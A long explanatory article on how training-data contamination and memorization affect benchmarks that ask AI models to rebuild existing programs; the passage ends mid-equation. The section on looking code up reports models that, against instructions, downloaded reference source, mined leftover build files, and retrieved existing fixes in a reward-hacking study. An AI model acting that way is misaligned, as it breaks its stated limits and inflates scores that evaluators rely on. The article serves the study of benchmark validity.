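# Does Training-Data Contamination Invalidate Benchmarks That Ask AI to Rebuild Existing Programs?

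## What are program-rebuilding benchmarks, and why might a model have seen the answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that lets people compare AI models. In a program-rebuilding benchmark, each task asks the model to write a new program that behaves like an existing one, without access to the existing program's source code. Source code is the text that programmers write and that other software converts into a form a computer can run. Researchers turned to these benchmarks because older coding benchmarks mostly covered small jobs, such as fixing a single bug, and the best models had become good at those.

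This kind of benchmark has no standard name, but "clone-from-spec benchmark" describes it well enough. The existing program is the target program, and its original source code is the reference code. The specification is whatever tells the model how the program should behave: a written description, user documentation, example tests, or a copy of the program that the model can run but not read.

Most target programs are open source, so anyone can download the reference code. AI companies train their models on large amounts of public code. A model that rebuilds a well-known program may therefore be doing impressive engineering or partly remembering the original code, and the score alone doesn't show which.

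### How a program gets into the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The developer collects a huge amount of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. The finished model has no stored files to consult, but it can reproduce a file if it predicts each successive token well enough, which is why training-data contamination is a concern.

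Source code makes up a good part of the training text, because a model has to be trained on a lot of code to learn to write software. Much of that code comes from GitHub, the largest site where programmers publish their projects.

A popular program exists online in many copies and versions. Users make forks, which are their own copies of the whole project, often with a few lines changed. Mirrors on other sites carry the same files. Linux distributions publish source packages, and package registries (online collections from which programmers install each other's code) keep every released version. Some projects paste a program into their own code. SQLite, a small database engine, is an extreme case, because its developers offer nearly all of its code as one very large file for this purpose. Programmers also write ports, which are versions in another language, and tutorials, forum answers and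 bug reports quote and explain the important functions. AI developers commonly remove exact duplicates from their training data, but modified forks, ports and tutorials aren't exact duplicates.

The targets in these benchmarks have had plenty of time to spread in this way. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median project among its 200 target programs is 7.9 years old and has 2,124 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). To stop models from fetching the code during the test, its instructions put places that hold copies off limits, including the original repository, its forks and mirrors, the source archives on project websites, and the caches where package managers keep downloaded code. A crawler gathering training data can reach most of these places.

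Contamination means that a model's training data includes material that gives away answers to a benchmark. It is almost safe to assume for the best-known target programs. Outsiders mostly can't confirm it for a given program, because leading AI companies don't publish full lists of what they train on. Benchmark makers tend to acknowledge the problem openly. The research group Epoch AI, for example, writes on the overview page for its *MirrorCode* benchmark that models have likely seen the original codebases in pretraining and that this might inflate their scores. But training on a file doesn't establish that a model can recall it, and a model that can recall it may have been able to rebuild the program without doing so.

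### One task from start to finish

jq, a command-line tool that filters and rearranges structured data, is one of ProgramBench's 200 targets, and it serves as well as any to show what the model goes through.

The model starts in a sealed container, a sort of disposable virtual computer, that holds the compiled jq program and its user documentation. The benchmark's builders have removed anything in the documentation about how the program works inside. For some other targets, they add sample files, such as images, that a model couldn't reasonably make. The container doesn't include the source code or the project's version history. File permissions let the model run jq but not read the program file, so it can't recover the logic by analyzing the machine code.

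From there the model works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command, for up to 1,000 steps or six hours. It can run jq on any input, for example to see how jq prints a very large number. It can write its own version in any programming language. It can't go online, and the rules forbid decompilers and tracing tools. At the end it submits its source code and a script that builds the code into a working program.

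After the model finishes, graders run hidden tests, which the model never sees while working. They first delete any file identical to the original executable, so that a model can't submit jq inside a thin wrapper. Each hidden test then runs the new program on some input and checks that it prints the same text, returns the same exit code (a number that signals success or failure), and leaves the same files on disk as the original. The median task has 770 hidden tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and a model's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Yang and colleagues also report how often a model passes at least 95% of the tests, as a measure of near misses.

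An AI agent wrote the tests and, unlike the models being tested, could read the reference code. It tracked which lines of the source its tests ran and added more tests to reach the rest. The pipeline then discarded any test that the original program didn't reliably pass or that a dummy program passed. So the tests target edge cases visible in the source, and a model that remembers the source would have an advantage on them over one that must find them by experiment. This advantage is probably not huge, because Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. But documented options can still behave unexpectedly on unusual input.

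The agent also had instructions to collect any behavioral tests already in the project. Some of the "hidden" tests therefore derive from tests in the same public repository as the code, so they are hidden only while the model works.

### What the model has to work from

The main benchmarks differ mostly in how much they give the model.

Commit0 (2024) gives the model the most structure. It removes the body of every function and class from 54 Python libraries but keeps the names and parameters, and the model must write the missing code. The score is the share of the library's own tests that pass. John Yang, ProgramBench's lead author, objected in an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that such a skeleton already settles the choice of language and much of the design. The original function names, in their original order, are also close to an ideal prompt for recall if the model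 was trained on the finished file.

NL2Repo-Bench replaces the skeleton with prose. A natural-language document conveys the expected structure, and the model creates the files and folders itself. Grading again relies on the original repository's tests, a practice that Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, criticize, because tests written to maintain one particular codebase may depend on internal helper functions that a correct rebuild has no reason to contain. (A model that remembers the original would have such a reason, so this kind of grading can reward recall directly.)

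E2E-SWE, which Ding and colleagues at Meta published on October 1, 2026, also starts from a written specification and an empty workspace, with no copy of the program to run. It has 186 tasks in 11 languages, a little over half of them in Python, and the median reference repository has about 7,400 lines of code. For each task, a software engineer working with a language model writes new tests and then the specification, and checks that everything the tests require is either in the specification or a standard convention of the field. The median task has 38 hidden tests, and the rebuilt program must pass all of them.

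ProgramBench provides a runnable copy of each program and its documentation, as with jq. The programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. They include FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the PHP interpreter.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluation organization METR, gives the model visible tests as well as the runnable copy and the documentation. It has 25 target programs, from Unix utilities to bioinformatics tools, and three of them are private. Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, which were taken from the original test suites, drawn from real-world data or generated with a language model's help. The model can check its work against the visible tests at any time, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden. Epoch AI explains that if all of them were visible, a model could build a lookup table of the expected outputs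 instead of writing the program. The rebuilt program's output must match the original's exactly on every test. Unlike ProgramBench, MirrorCode specifies the programming language the model must use. The 22 public targets, in six languages each, make 132 tasks.

| Benchmark | What the model gets | Targets | What grading requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Code with the function bodies erased | 54 Python libraries | Score is the share of the library's own tests passed |
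| NL2Repo-Bench | Written description of the repository | Whole repositories | The original repository's tests |
| E2E-SWE | Written specification | 186 repositories, median about 7,400 lines | All hidden tests (median 38), written anew |
| ProgramBench | Runnable copy, documentation | 200 programs, median about 8,600 lines | All hidden tests (median 770) |
| MirrorCode | Runnable copy, documentation, visible tests | 25 programs, 3 of them private | All tests, about a third of them hidden |

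Remembering the original program can help a model more on some of these benchmarks than on others. If the specification describes every behavior that the tests check, as Ding and colleagues intend, a model gains little from remembering what the program does, though remembering how it was implemented could still save work. In ProgramBench, the model has to discover the program's behavior by experiment, so remembering that behavior could also replace the experiments.

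### Scores so far

When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models Yang and colleagues tested resolved any task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These models had very likely trained on code from SQLite, FFmpeg and many of the other targets, so exposure to the code alone doesn't produce a full pass.

The zero score lasted about a week, until GPT 5.5 resolved cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest targets. Yang told Snorkel AI that the model's solution was entirely in Python, unlike the original. Yang guessed at the time that a model would reach 80% in a year or a year and a half. By September, scores had risen to several percent. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an independent evaluator's page on a model released that month, appears to list the model at 7.00% on ProgramBench, third among 66 models. The margin of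 error is 1.81 points, which is what resolving 14 of 200 tasks would give.

MirrorCode scores were above zero from the start. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the first results for METR on April 10, 2026, and presented them as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, an edge case in a rarely used command for editing date annotations, so the task strictly remained unsolved.

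Epoch AI now runs a leaderboard on the 15 medium and large targets, including private ones, each in two languages (generally Go and the much less common Ada). A model gets three attempts per task, each with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved. It reports that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they did show signs of having memorized. It concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed.

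Scores are by far the highest on E2E-SWE. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues reported resolve rates for 13 models, averaged over four runs, ranging from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. They contrast these results with earlier benchmarks of the same kind, such as NL2Repo-Bench, on which models had fully resolved almost no tasks.

The score gaps between these benchmarks are weak evidence about memorization. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 22.6% of E2E-SWE and 0% of ProgramBench, although the typical target is about the same size in both and the model had presumably seen a good share of each. The grading differs a lot. If a rebuilt program has a 0.1% chance of failing any given test, and the tests are (unrealistically) independent, it passes all 38 tests of a typical E2E-SWE task 96% of the time, but all 770 tests of a typical ProgramBench task only 46% of the time. Real test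 failures tend to occur together, so the true effect is smaller, but gotree's one failure in 2,001 tests is the kind of near miss the calculation describes. The fuller specification in E2E-SWE presumably helps as well. These differences could easily outweigh any effect of contamination, so measuring that effect requires a comparison that holds the rest of the design fixed.

### Looking the code up is a different problem

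A model can also fetch the reference code during the test. This is more clearly cheating than remembering the code, but the two are easy to confuse because the original code ends up in the answer either way.

In early trials of ProgramBench, the models had internet access. Claude Opus 4.5, working on a journal-keeping program called tui-journal, identified the project and downloaded its source from GitHub. Models typically identified a project from the program's own help text. To measure how often models looked up the source, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access, instructed them not to look it up, and had nine AI judges (three each from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families) read the record of every attempt. They flagged a task as cheating if at least five judges saw a violation.

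The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. GPT 5 mini's rate may be low mainly because it takes so few steps, only about 15 per task in the normal setting. For the other three, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged attempts. Some models copied the repository directly, while others installed the program through a package manager and read the source code included with it.

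These percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. The main dispute was about dependencies, the third-party libraries that a program builds on. On a target called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source of several of these libraries in a local cache, but not that of handlr itself. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. On another target, the model read public documentation for the project's published package, and four judges called it cheating while five didn't. So the 36% probably includes some conduct that a reasonable person would allow, and the judges may also have missed some subtler cheating.

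Looking up answers can badly distort scores when a benchmark's design allows it. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that programmers have already made to real projects. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on that benchmark. When Jain's team at the coding-tool company Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

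Yang and colleagues stopped trying to police internet use and blocked access instead. E2E-SWE and MirrorCode also keep models offline. Yang and colleagues also had to keep the original source code out of the model's container. In an early version of the benchmark, they built each program inside the container and then used a script to delete the source, but the script often missed build leftovers and hidden files, and models found them. Now they build the program in one container and copy only the finished executable into another. Models can still try other shortcuts, and Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team has seen agents game the benchmark even with the internet blocked.

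Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers. The help text that let Claude Opus 4.5 find tui-journal on GitHub is still available offline, and a model that recognizes the program can draw on whatever it retains of the code. The ProgramBench instructions require a model that recognizes the program to work only from the behavior it observes, but nobody can enforce this. A judge can spot a download by its command in the log, but a function recalled from training is logged like any other code the model writes.

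## What would it take for contamination to invalidate a score?

A score is valid or invalid only for a particular claim. A driving test on an empty road can show that someone knows how to steer and brake, but it shows little about how they cope with heavy traffic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the psychological concept of construct validity to AI benchmarks, defining it as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers offered any evidence of this kind.

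A contaminated benchmark can still be useful. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over time. They still call it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but are more cautious about reading the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

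### Five claims that a score might support

People use clone-from-spec scores to argue for at least five different things:

- The model can rebuild this program.
- The model can build programs of similar size that it has never seen.
- Model A is better at this kind of work than model B.
- Models are improving.
- The task would take a human weeks, so the model can do weeks of new work.

A score can show that a model can rebuild a particular program even if the model recalled the code from its training data. If its version of jq passes every test, it behaves like jq on the tested inputs, and somebody who wants jq in another programming language can use it. But jq already exists and is free, so few people care about a score as evidence that a model can rebuild it.

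Most readers want to know how well an AI would rebuild a program it hasn't seen. Any part of the score that came from remembering source code won't carry over to such a program. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to generalize to an unseen codebase.

This claim could fail even without contamination. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that a model that does well on a benchmark can generally do similar tasks, provided that nobody trained it on the test. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, replied that "similar" is very hard to define. For example, an unseen program usually comes without a runnable copy that shows the correct output for any input, so a model could do well on MirrorCode without help from memory and still struggle with a vaguer request.

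A common way to check a benchmark's validity is to see whether it agrees with other benchmarks of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats this agreement as one of two core criteria. The check does little to rule out contamination here, because most coding benchmarks draw on the same public repositories, and a model that has memorized a lot of GitHub could do well on all of them.

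The claim about weeks of work depends on an estimate of human effort as well as on the score. Adamczewski said on the podcast that MirrorCode's human time estimates are guesses without data behind them, and called one "extremely speculative". The estimates also assume the engineer starts from nothing. An engineer who had written gotree before would rebuild it much faster, and a model that remembers gotree is in a somewhat similar position. If recall saved the model half of a ten-week job, the result would be evidence that it can do about five weeks of new work.

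Whether recall undermines a comparison between models, or a trend over time, depends on how much it adds to each score.

### Score inflation

Score inflation is the model's score minus the score that the same model would have had if the target programs had been absent from its training data. For a benchmark with $N$ tasks:

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[P_i(\text{pass, trained with the program}) - P_i(\text{pass, trained without it})\big]$$

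The formula uses probabilities because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programs and the model can recall 30 of them from its training data. It passes 70% of those 30, but would have passed only 50% without recall. It passes 50% of the other 70. Its score is (21 + 35) / 100 = 56%, which is 6 points higher than the 50% it would have scored without recall.

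The model may well have trained on all 100 of these programs. It has memorized 30 and passes 21 of those, but it would have passed 15 of the 21 without memorization, so memorization changed the result for only 6 programs. An honest report that the model "has seen 100% of the benchmark" or "has memorized 30% of it" would therefore greatly overstate how much contamination affected the score.

Outsiders can observe that the model passes 70% of the programs it remembers and 50% of the rest, but they can't observe that it would have passed 50% of the remembered programs without remembering them. The inflation depends on this unobserved rate. If the remembered programs are easy and the model would have passed 65% of them anyway, the inflation is only 1.5 points. If they are hard and it would have passed 30%, the inflation is 12 points. The observed pass rates and the overall score of 56% are the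 same in all three cases, so comparing remembered programs with the rest can't distinguish them.

To measure directly how a model would score if it had never trained on the target programs, someone would have to train a second model that is identical except that its data excludes them. This is too expensive for leading models, but an outsider can compare a model's scores on public and private tasks. *CleanScore* (2026) does this with a private control set. Its estimate of score inflation rises with the amount of leaked test material and stays near zero for models trained only on legitimate data.

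In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created both versions of the model on a small scale. Singh invented 2,048 short database and Python tasks, each with four possible answers. An arbitrary private rule determined the correct answer, so skill didn't help. Singh then fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't.

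The copies that hadn't seen the answer got about 25% right, as expected from guessing. The copies that had seen it did better by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain is real but surprisingly small given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, though Singh also applied the extra training at well under full strength, which presumably weakened recall. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to program rebuilding, where models are exposed to the code during pretraining, have to write thousands of lines, and can often succeed without remembering anything. But the experiment does measure how much exposure changes the score, which studies of whether a model has seen something can't do.

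The formula implies that inflation can't be larger than the score, so the 0% that every model got when ProgramBench came out contained no inflation. Inflation could in principle account for none, some or all of the 7% that Claude Fable 5.1 reached by September. It can also be negative on a given task, for example if the model remembers an old version of the program that behaves differently from the one in the tests.

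A program counts as resolved only if it passes every hidden test, so the effect of recall on the resolve rate depends on what a model remembers as well as how much. A model could remember most of a program's code and still fail one test, in which case recall adds nothing to the resolve rate. But if it remembered a single odd behavior that it probably wouldn't have found by experiment, that could turn a near miss like gotree's into a full pass.

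### Rankings and trends

Contamination can change the order of models only if it inflates some scores more than others. The model from the example scores 56% but would have scored 50% without recall. It would rank 2 points above a model that scores 54% and remembers none of the programs, although it is really 4 points weaker. Two models switch places when the weaker one's extra inflation is larger than the real gap between them, so rankings are least reliable when models are close in ability. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't correct the unequal inflation.

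Models seem to differ in how much they remember. Ding and colleagues found that some models' solutions overlapped heavily with the original code, while others' overlapped little. This difference is a reason not to assume that contamination inflates all models' scores equally, although overlap alone doesn't show that a score is inflated.

In a training experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a contaminated model outscored one trained on far more clean data, though the contamination was deliberate and the questions were in math and science. One version of a small model trained on about 14,000 examples, which included six entire benchmarks repeated three times. It scored 44.5% on one of them, Minerva Math, while a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the version with more clean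 data still won by 61.2% to 53.3%. Training on the test questions three times didn't always raise the score, either. On AMC23, a competition test, the contaminated version got 77.5%, the same as a version trained on 15,000 clean examples.

Contamination threatens the claim that models are improving if the inflation it causes grows over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how contamination can make scores rise at a different rate from the underlying skill. If inflation is 6 points this year and 6 points next year, the rise in scores is still real. Most of ProgramBench's targets were public for years before any of the tested models existed, so growing exposure to the original source is probably not the main concern. Two other causes of growing inflation seem more likely: newer models may memorize more of their training data, or they may train on solutions and discussions posted since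 the benchmark came out.

Trends can also mislead for reasons unrelated to memorization. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists contamination as one of at least five factors that determine a score, along with the system itself, the software that runs the test, the effort allowed and the choice of tasks. The effort allowed on MirrorCode, for example, has increased. Epoch AI gave most attempts in the original experiments 1 billion tokens, and its leaderboard now allows 10 billion, so Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

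How much inflation invalidates a score depends on the claim someone bases on it. Six points of inflation would invalidate a claim that one model beats another by two points, but would hardly matter to a claim that a model can rebuild roughly half of the programs of a certain kind.

### Which kinds of memory should count as skill?

So far, "remembering a program" has meant several things. A model asked to rebuild jq might reproduce the text of the source code from memory. It might reproduce the logic, such as how jq backtracks to produce several results from one input, in different code or another programming language (researchers call this functional memorization if a model that wasn't trained on the code couldn't do the same). It might have learned jq's behavior, for instance that adding null to a number leaves the number unchanged. Or it might have learned only the domain, in this case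 the JSON format and the usual conventions of command-line tools.

Hardly anyone would count reciting the text as engineering skill. It may be useful, since programmers often reuse existing code, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model could build a program that nobody has written yet.

Logic is harder to judge because the same source file can teach both general techniques and details specific to one program. Experienced engineers are valuable partly because they remember how earlier systems worked, and a model that learned from jq how to write a backtracking interpreter can likewise use the technique elsewhere. But if all it remembers is the peculiar order in which jq carries out certain steps, that knowledge is useful only for jq.

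The comparison with human engineers is most persuasive for familiarity with a program's behavior. A company that wanted a clone of jq would happily hire someone who had used jq for ten years, and nobody would call that person's knowledge cheating. But ProgramBench (Yang et al.) is partly meant to test whether a model can work out a program's behavior by experiment, and a model that already knows the behavior skips that part of the test.

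*MindForge* (2026) offers a little evidence on familiarity. It describes a model trained to rebuild programs from a runnable copy, without their source code. In a separate bug-fixing benchmark, 14 tasks came from projects the model had practiced rebuilding. It passed 11 of them before the training and 12 after, and the extra one was a jq task. This suggests that familiarity doesn't help a great deal, but 14 tasks are very few, and the training might have helped with the jq task for other reasons.

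Domain knowledge is what most people mean by skill, so excluding it would make little sense, but some definitions of contamination come close to doing so. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) treats training data as a form of contamination if it comes from roughly the same distribution as the test, even if it contains no test items. If a benchmark is made of ordinary open-source tools, a broad reading of this definition would rule out any model that had learned to program from such tools.

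The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, makes the general case for leniency. Human programmers often download several existing implementations of what they want to build, read them carefully and take strong inspiration from them, which Sanfilippo finds perfectly acceptable. In an experiment Sanfilippo ran, Claude Code wrote an emulator for the Z80, an old processor, in under half an hour from documentation alone. It built the program piece by piece and fixed bugs along the way, which looked to Sanfilippo like a human at work and not like a model unpacking a stored copy. Sanfilippo seems right that the model wasn't copying stored text, but it may still have remembered the design, since a programmer who remembers a design also writes it out piece by piece and makes mistakes.

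The human comparison also has a limit that antirez doesn't discuss. A good engineer might know ten of ProgramBench's 200 targets well, which would barely affect their average, but a leading model has probably trained on nearly all of them. A score on well-known public programs may therefore overstate how well the model would do on private work, even though it would be a reasonable estimate for the engineer.

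For the claim about unseen programs, the sensible rule is to count as skill any knowledge that would still help with an unseen program, which includes domain knowledge and general techniques but not facts about jq. Anyone who measures inflation still has to decide what "trained without the program" means. What the model learned about jq from manuals and forum answers counts as skill if the phrase means only without jq's source code, but as inflation if it means without any text about jq.

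### The clean-room comparison

Software companies faced a related problem long before language models. A company that wants to write a compatible version of someone else's program has to avoid copying the copyrighted code. One precaution is a clean room, in which one team reads the original source and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the source writes the new program from that specification.

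A 2026 dispute tested how far this idea applies to AI. Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a popular Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. He used Claude to rewrite it in five days so he could release it under a more permissive license. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that this was not a clean room because the maintainers had ample exposure to the old code. Blanchard answered that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that the end was independent code (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

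Blanchard's account is unusually informative about recall. Claude had chardet in its training data, and when Blanchard asked it to describe the library from memory, it explained the architecture in detail. It also got the hierarchy of components wrong, left several out, misremembered a formula and invented names for constants. Yet a plagiarism detector found an average similarity of just 0.04% between the new version and the one before it, whereas most pairs of consecutive older versions scored above 80%. The new design was also quite different. So a model can know a program well and still write something else, at least when someone asks it for a new design. (Blanchard has an obvious stake in this conclusion, and Claude did read some of the old files during the project, partly at Blanchard's request.)

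Corbet points out that the similarity figures can miss derived code. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a detector would find little similarity, but most people would say that the new code derived from the old. Likewise, in a benchmark, low overlap in wording is good evidence that a model didn't recite the original code, but only weak evidence that it didn't recall the logic.

AI researchers sometimes use "clean room" in a looser sense than the traditional one. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* calls its compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it. The traditional rule requires that the implementer has never read the original program's code. Claude would almost certainly fail that rule, because existing C compilers are among the best-known open-source programs and it would have read their code in training.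 The sealed containers of ProgramBench and MirrorCode are clean rooms only in Carlini's sense.

Even the strict rule would be an imperfect model for benchmarks, because copyright protects the expression of an idea in code but not the idea itself. A model that reproduces the original's logic in different wording might avoid a copyright problem but still have an inflated score. Copying a long comment word for word might create a copyright problem without affecting the test results.

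### Who thinks what

The strictest position is that any exposure disqualifies a result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular bug-fixing benchmark, comes closest to stating this position. OpenAI writes that models must never train on the problems and solutions used to evaluate them, and compares doing so to handing out an exam in advance. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much exposure models had to it.

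In practice OpenAI was more flexible than a zero-exposure rule would allow. It also argued from evidence that exposure changed results, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement even though its own checks had found some contamination there, which it judged rarer and less serious. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so avoiding contamination is clearly not enough to make a benchmark sound. A strict zero-exposure rule would be easy to state, and nobody would have to measure how much exposure inflates scores. But it would throw out almost every clone-from-spec result on public programs, including the failures, which are informative because the model failed despite the advantage of exposure.

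Singh represents the view that exposure matters only if it changed the score. *FictionalQA* (2025) similarly defines a leak as contamination if it inflates performance and so makes the benchmark less useful for ranking models or making decisions. Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to MirrorCode when it points to programs that models rebuilt without showing signs of having memorized them. This position is the most sensible in principle, because the claims people care about are about ability. But the effect is hard to measure, and people can easily mistake "nobody has shown that recall mattered" for "recall didn't matter". *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) offers a useful way to avoid this mistake, by treating the score and the confidence it deserves as separate quantities. For example, a score of 60% that might be heavily inflated can deserve less confidence than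 an uncontaminated 50%.

A more modest option is to keep the scores and narrow the claim. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the coding tasks in *PolyCodeEval* from 58 open-source repositories. In the hardest setting, an agent gets written requirements and an empty workspace. OpenAI's coding agent Codex fully passed 20.7% of these tasks, and Claude Code fully passed 22.4%. Yang, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions and withheld the original code, but say they can't fully exclude memorization. They therefore present their results as measurements of performance on "public, real-world repository tasks" rather than as contamination-free estimates of generalization.

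That is a reasonable default when nobody has measured the inflation, though it gives up the claim that most readers want. That loss matters less for several of PolyCodeEval's own comparisons, in which Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran the same model with different methods of finding relevant code. Anything the model remembered probably affected all the methods to a similar degree. But Codex and Claude Code used different models, so the 1.7-point gap between them in the hardest setting could easily come from differences in what those models remember.

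## What can a model remember of a program it was trained on?

A model trained on jq's source code may reproduce long stretches of it, rebuild some of its functions in different code, or do neither. Much of the best evidence comes from books and web text, because researchers have studied those more closely than software.

### How training stores a passage

Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization (the ability to reproduce training text exactly or almost exactly) by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original text. If the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, the chance of getting the whole passage is the product of the chances of getting each token:

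$$P(\text{passage}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

This product shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will produce a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time and a 100-token passage about 0.003% of the time. So a model that reliably recites a long passage must be nearly certain of almost every token, which in prose almost never happens by luck. Cooper and colleagues tested about 62,000 passages from a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being produced word for word.

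A model doesn't store a memorized passage in one place. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab traced how a model recites the opening of *Harry Potter*, in which the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from an unrelated prompt and checked which output tokens changed. The word "thank" depended on the name Dursley in the prompt, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", so ordinary knowledge of English was probably enough to supply it. A model may therefore store only part of a passage and fill in the rest with general skill.

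The prompt didn't have to be exact either. The model gave the same continuation when the researchers changed the family's name to Weasley. If code works the same way, a model wouldn't need a file's exact first lines to start recalling it, and the program's help text might be enough. That is a guess, because the experiment only varied the wording of one sentence.

### Repetition, model size and the prompt

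Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Within two years, researchers had found that this copying depends mainly on how often the text appears in the training data, how large the model is, and how much of the original the prompt contains. Later work has mostly refined these findings.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found that a model's ability to recite a text improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of repeats, so going from 10 copies to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Text that compresses well needed fewer repeats. Source code usually compresses well, so it may be easier to memorize than prose of the same length.

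Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, found a sharper threshold in very small models, which they trained on up to 3,162 copies of a set of math problems with solutions. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer did about as well as models that had never seen the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. These thresholds probably don't carry over to today's leading models, which are larger and train on far more text. In the study, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect.

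It is less clear whether a model can memorize a text from a single copy. The Stanford AI Lab researchers found that a model needs to see a text a fair number of times to recite it, and that some texts apparently memorized after one exposure weren't learned from that exposure. In one case, a model completed a list of medical abbreviations word for word, but an earlier version that hadn't yet reached that text in training could do the same. Duan and colleagues did find passages that a model seemed to retain after one exposure, and some of these memories disappeared and came back later in training without another exposure. But their examples include an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel and a website's standard disclaimer, and similar versions of both probably appeared elsewhere in the data. For well-known target programs the question hardly matters, because forks, mirrors and packaged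 releases supply plenty of copies unless the model's developer removes them.

Larger models generally recite more, but models of similar size can differ widely. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist*, piece by piece, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and about 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B. Training data and methods evidently matter a lot, so nobody can tell from a model's size alone how much of SQLite it remembers.

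A longer prompt can lead a model to reproduce memorized text that a short one doesn't. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Rebuilding benchmarks mostly don't give the model original code to work from, though Commit0 provides a skeleton of it. But any passage that a model reproduces correctly becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so once it starts reproducing a program, its own output can help it recall more.

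Studies of how much code models memorize tend to test code that has several copies in the training data. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tests whether models reproduce Java code exactly, using pretraining samples that appear more than three times in the training data. Its results are therefore a better guide to what a model remembers of a popular library than of an obscure one.

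### Are whole programs too long to recite?

One argument against worrying about recital is that programs are too long to reproduce from memory. The gotree toolkit in MirrorCode has about 16,000 lines, or roughly 160,000 tokens at ten tokens per line. If a model recalled each token with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect copy would be $0.9999^{160{,}000} \approx e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million.

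This figure depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. At 0.99999 per token, the chance is one in five. A more serious problem is the assumption that errors are independent. A model that is partway through reciting a text seems less likely to make a mistake in what comes next than one that is just starting.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this by tracking the prediction error at each position $t$ in a solution, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. It roughly followed

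$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

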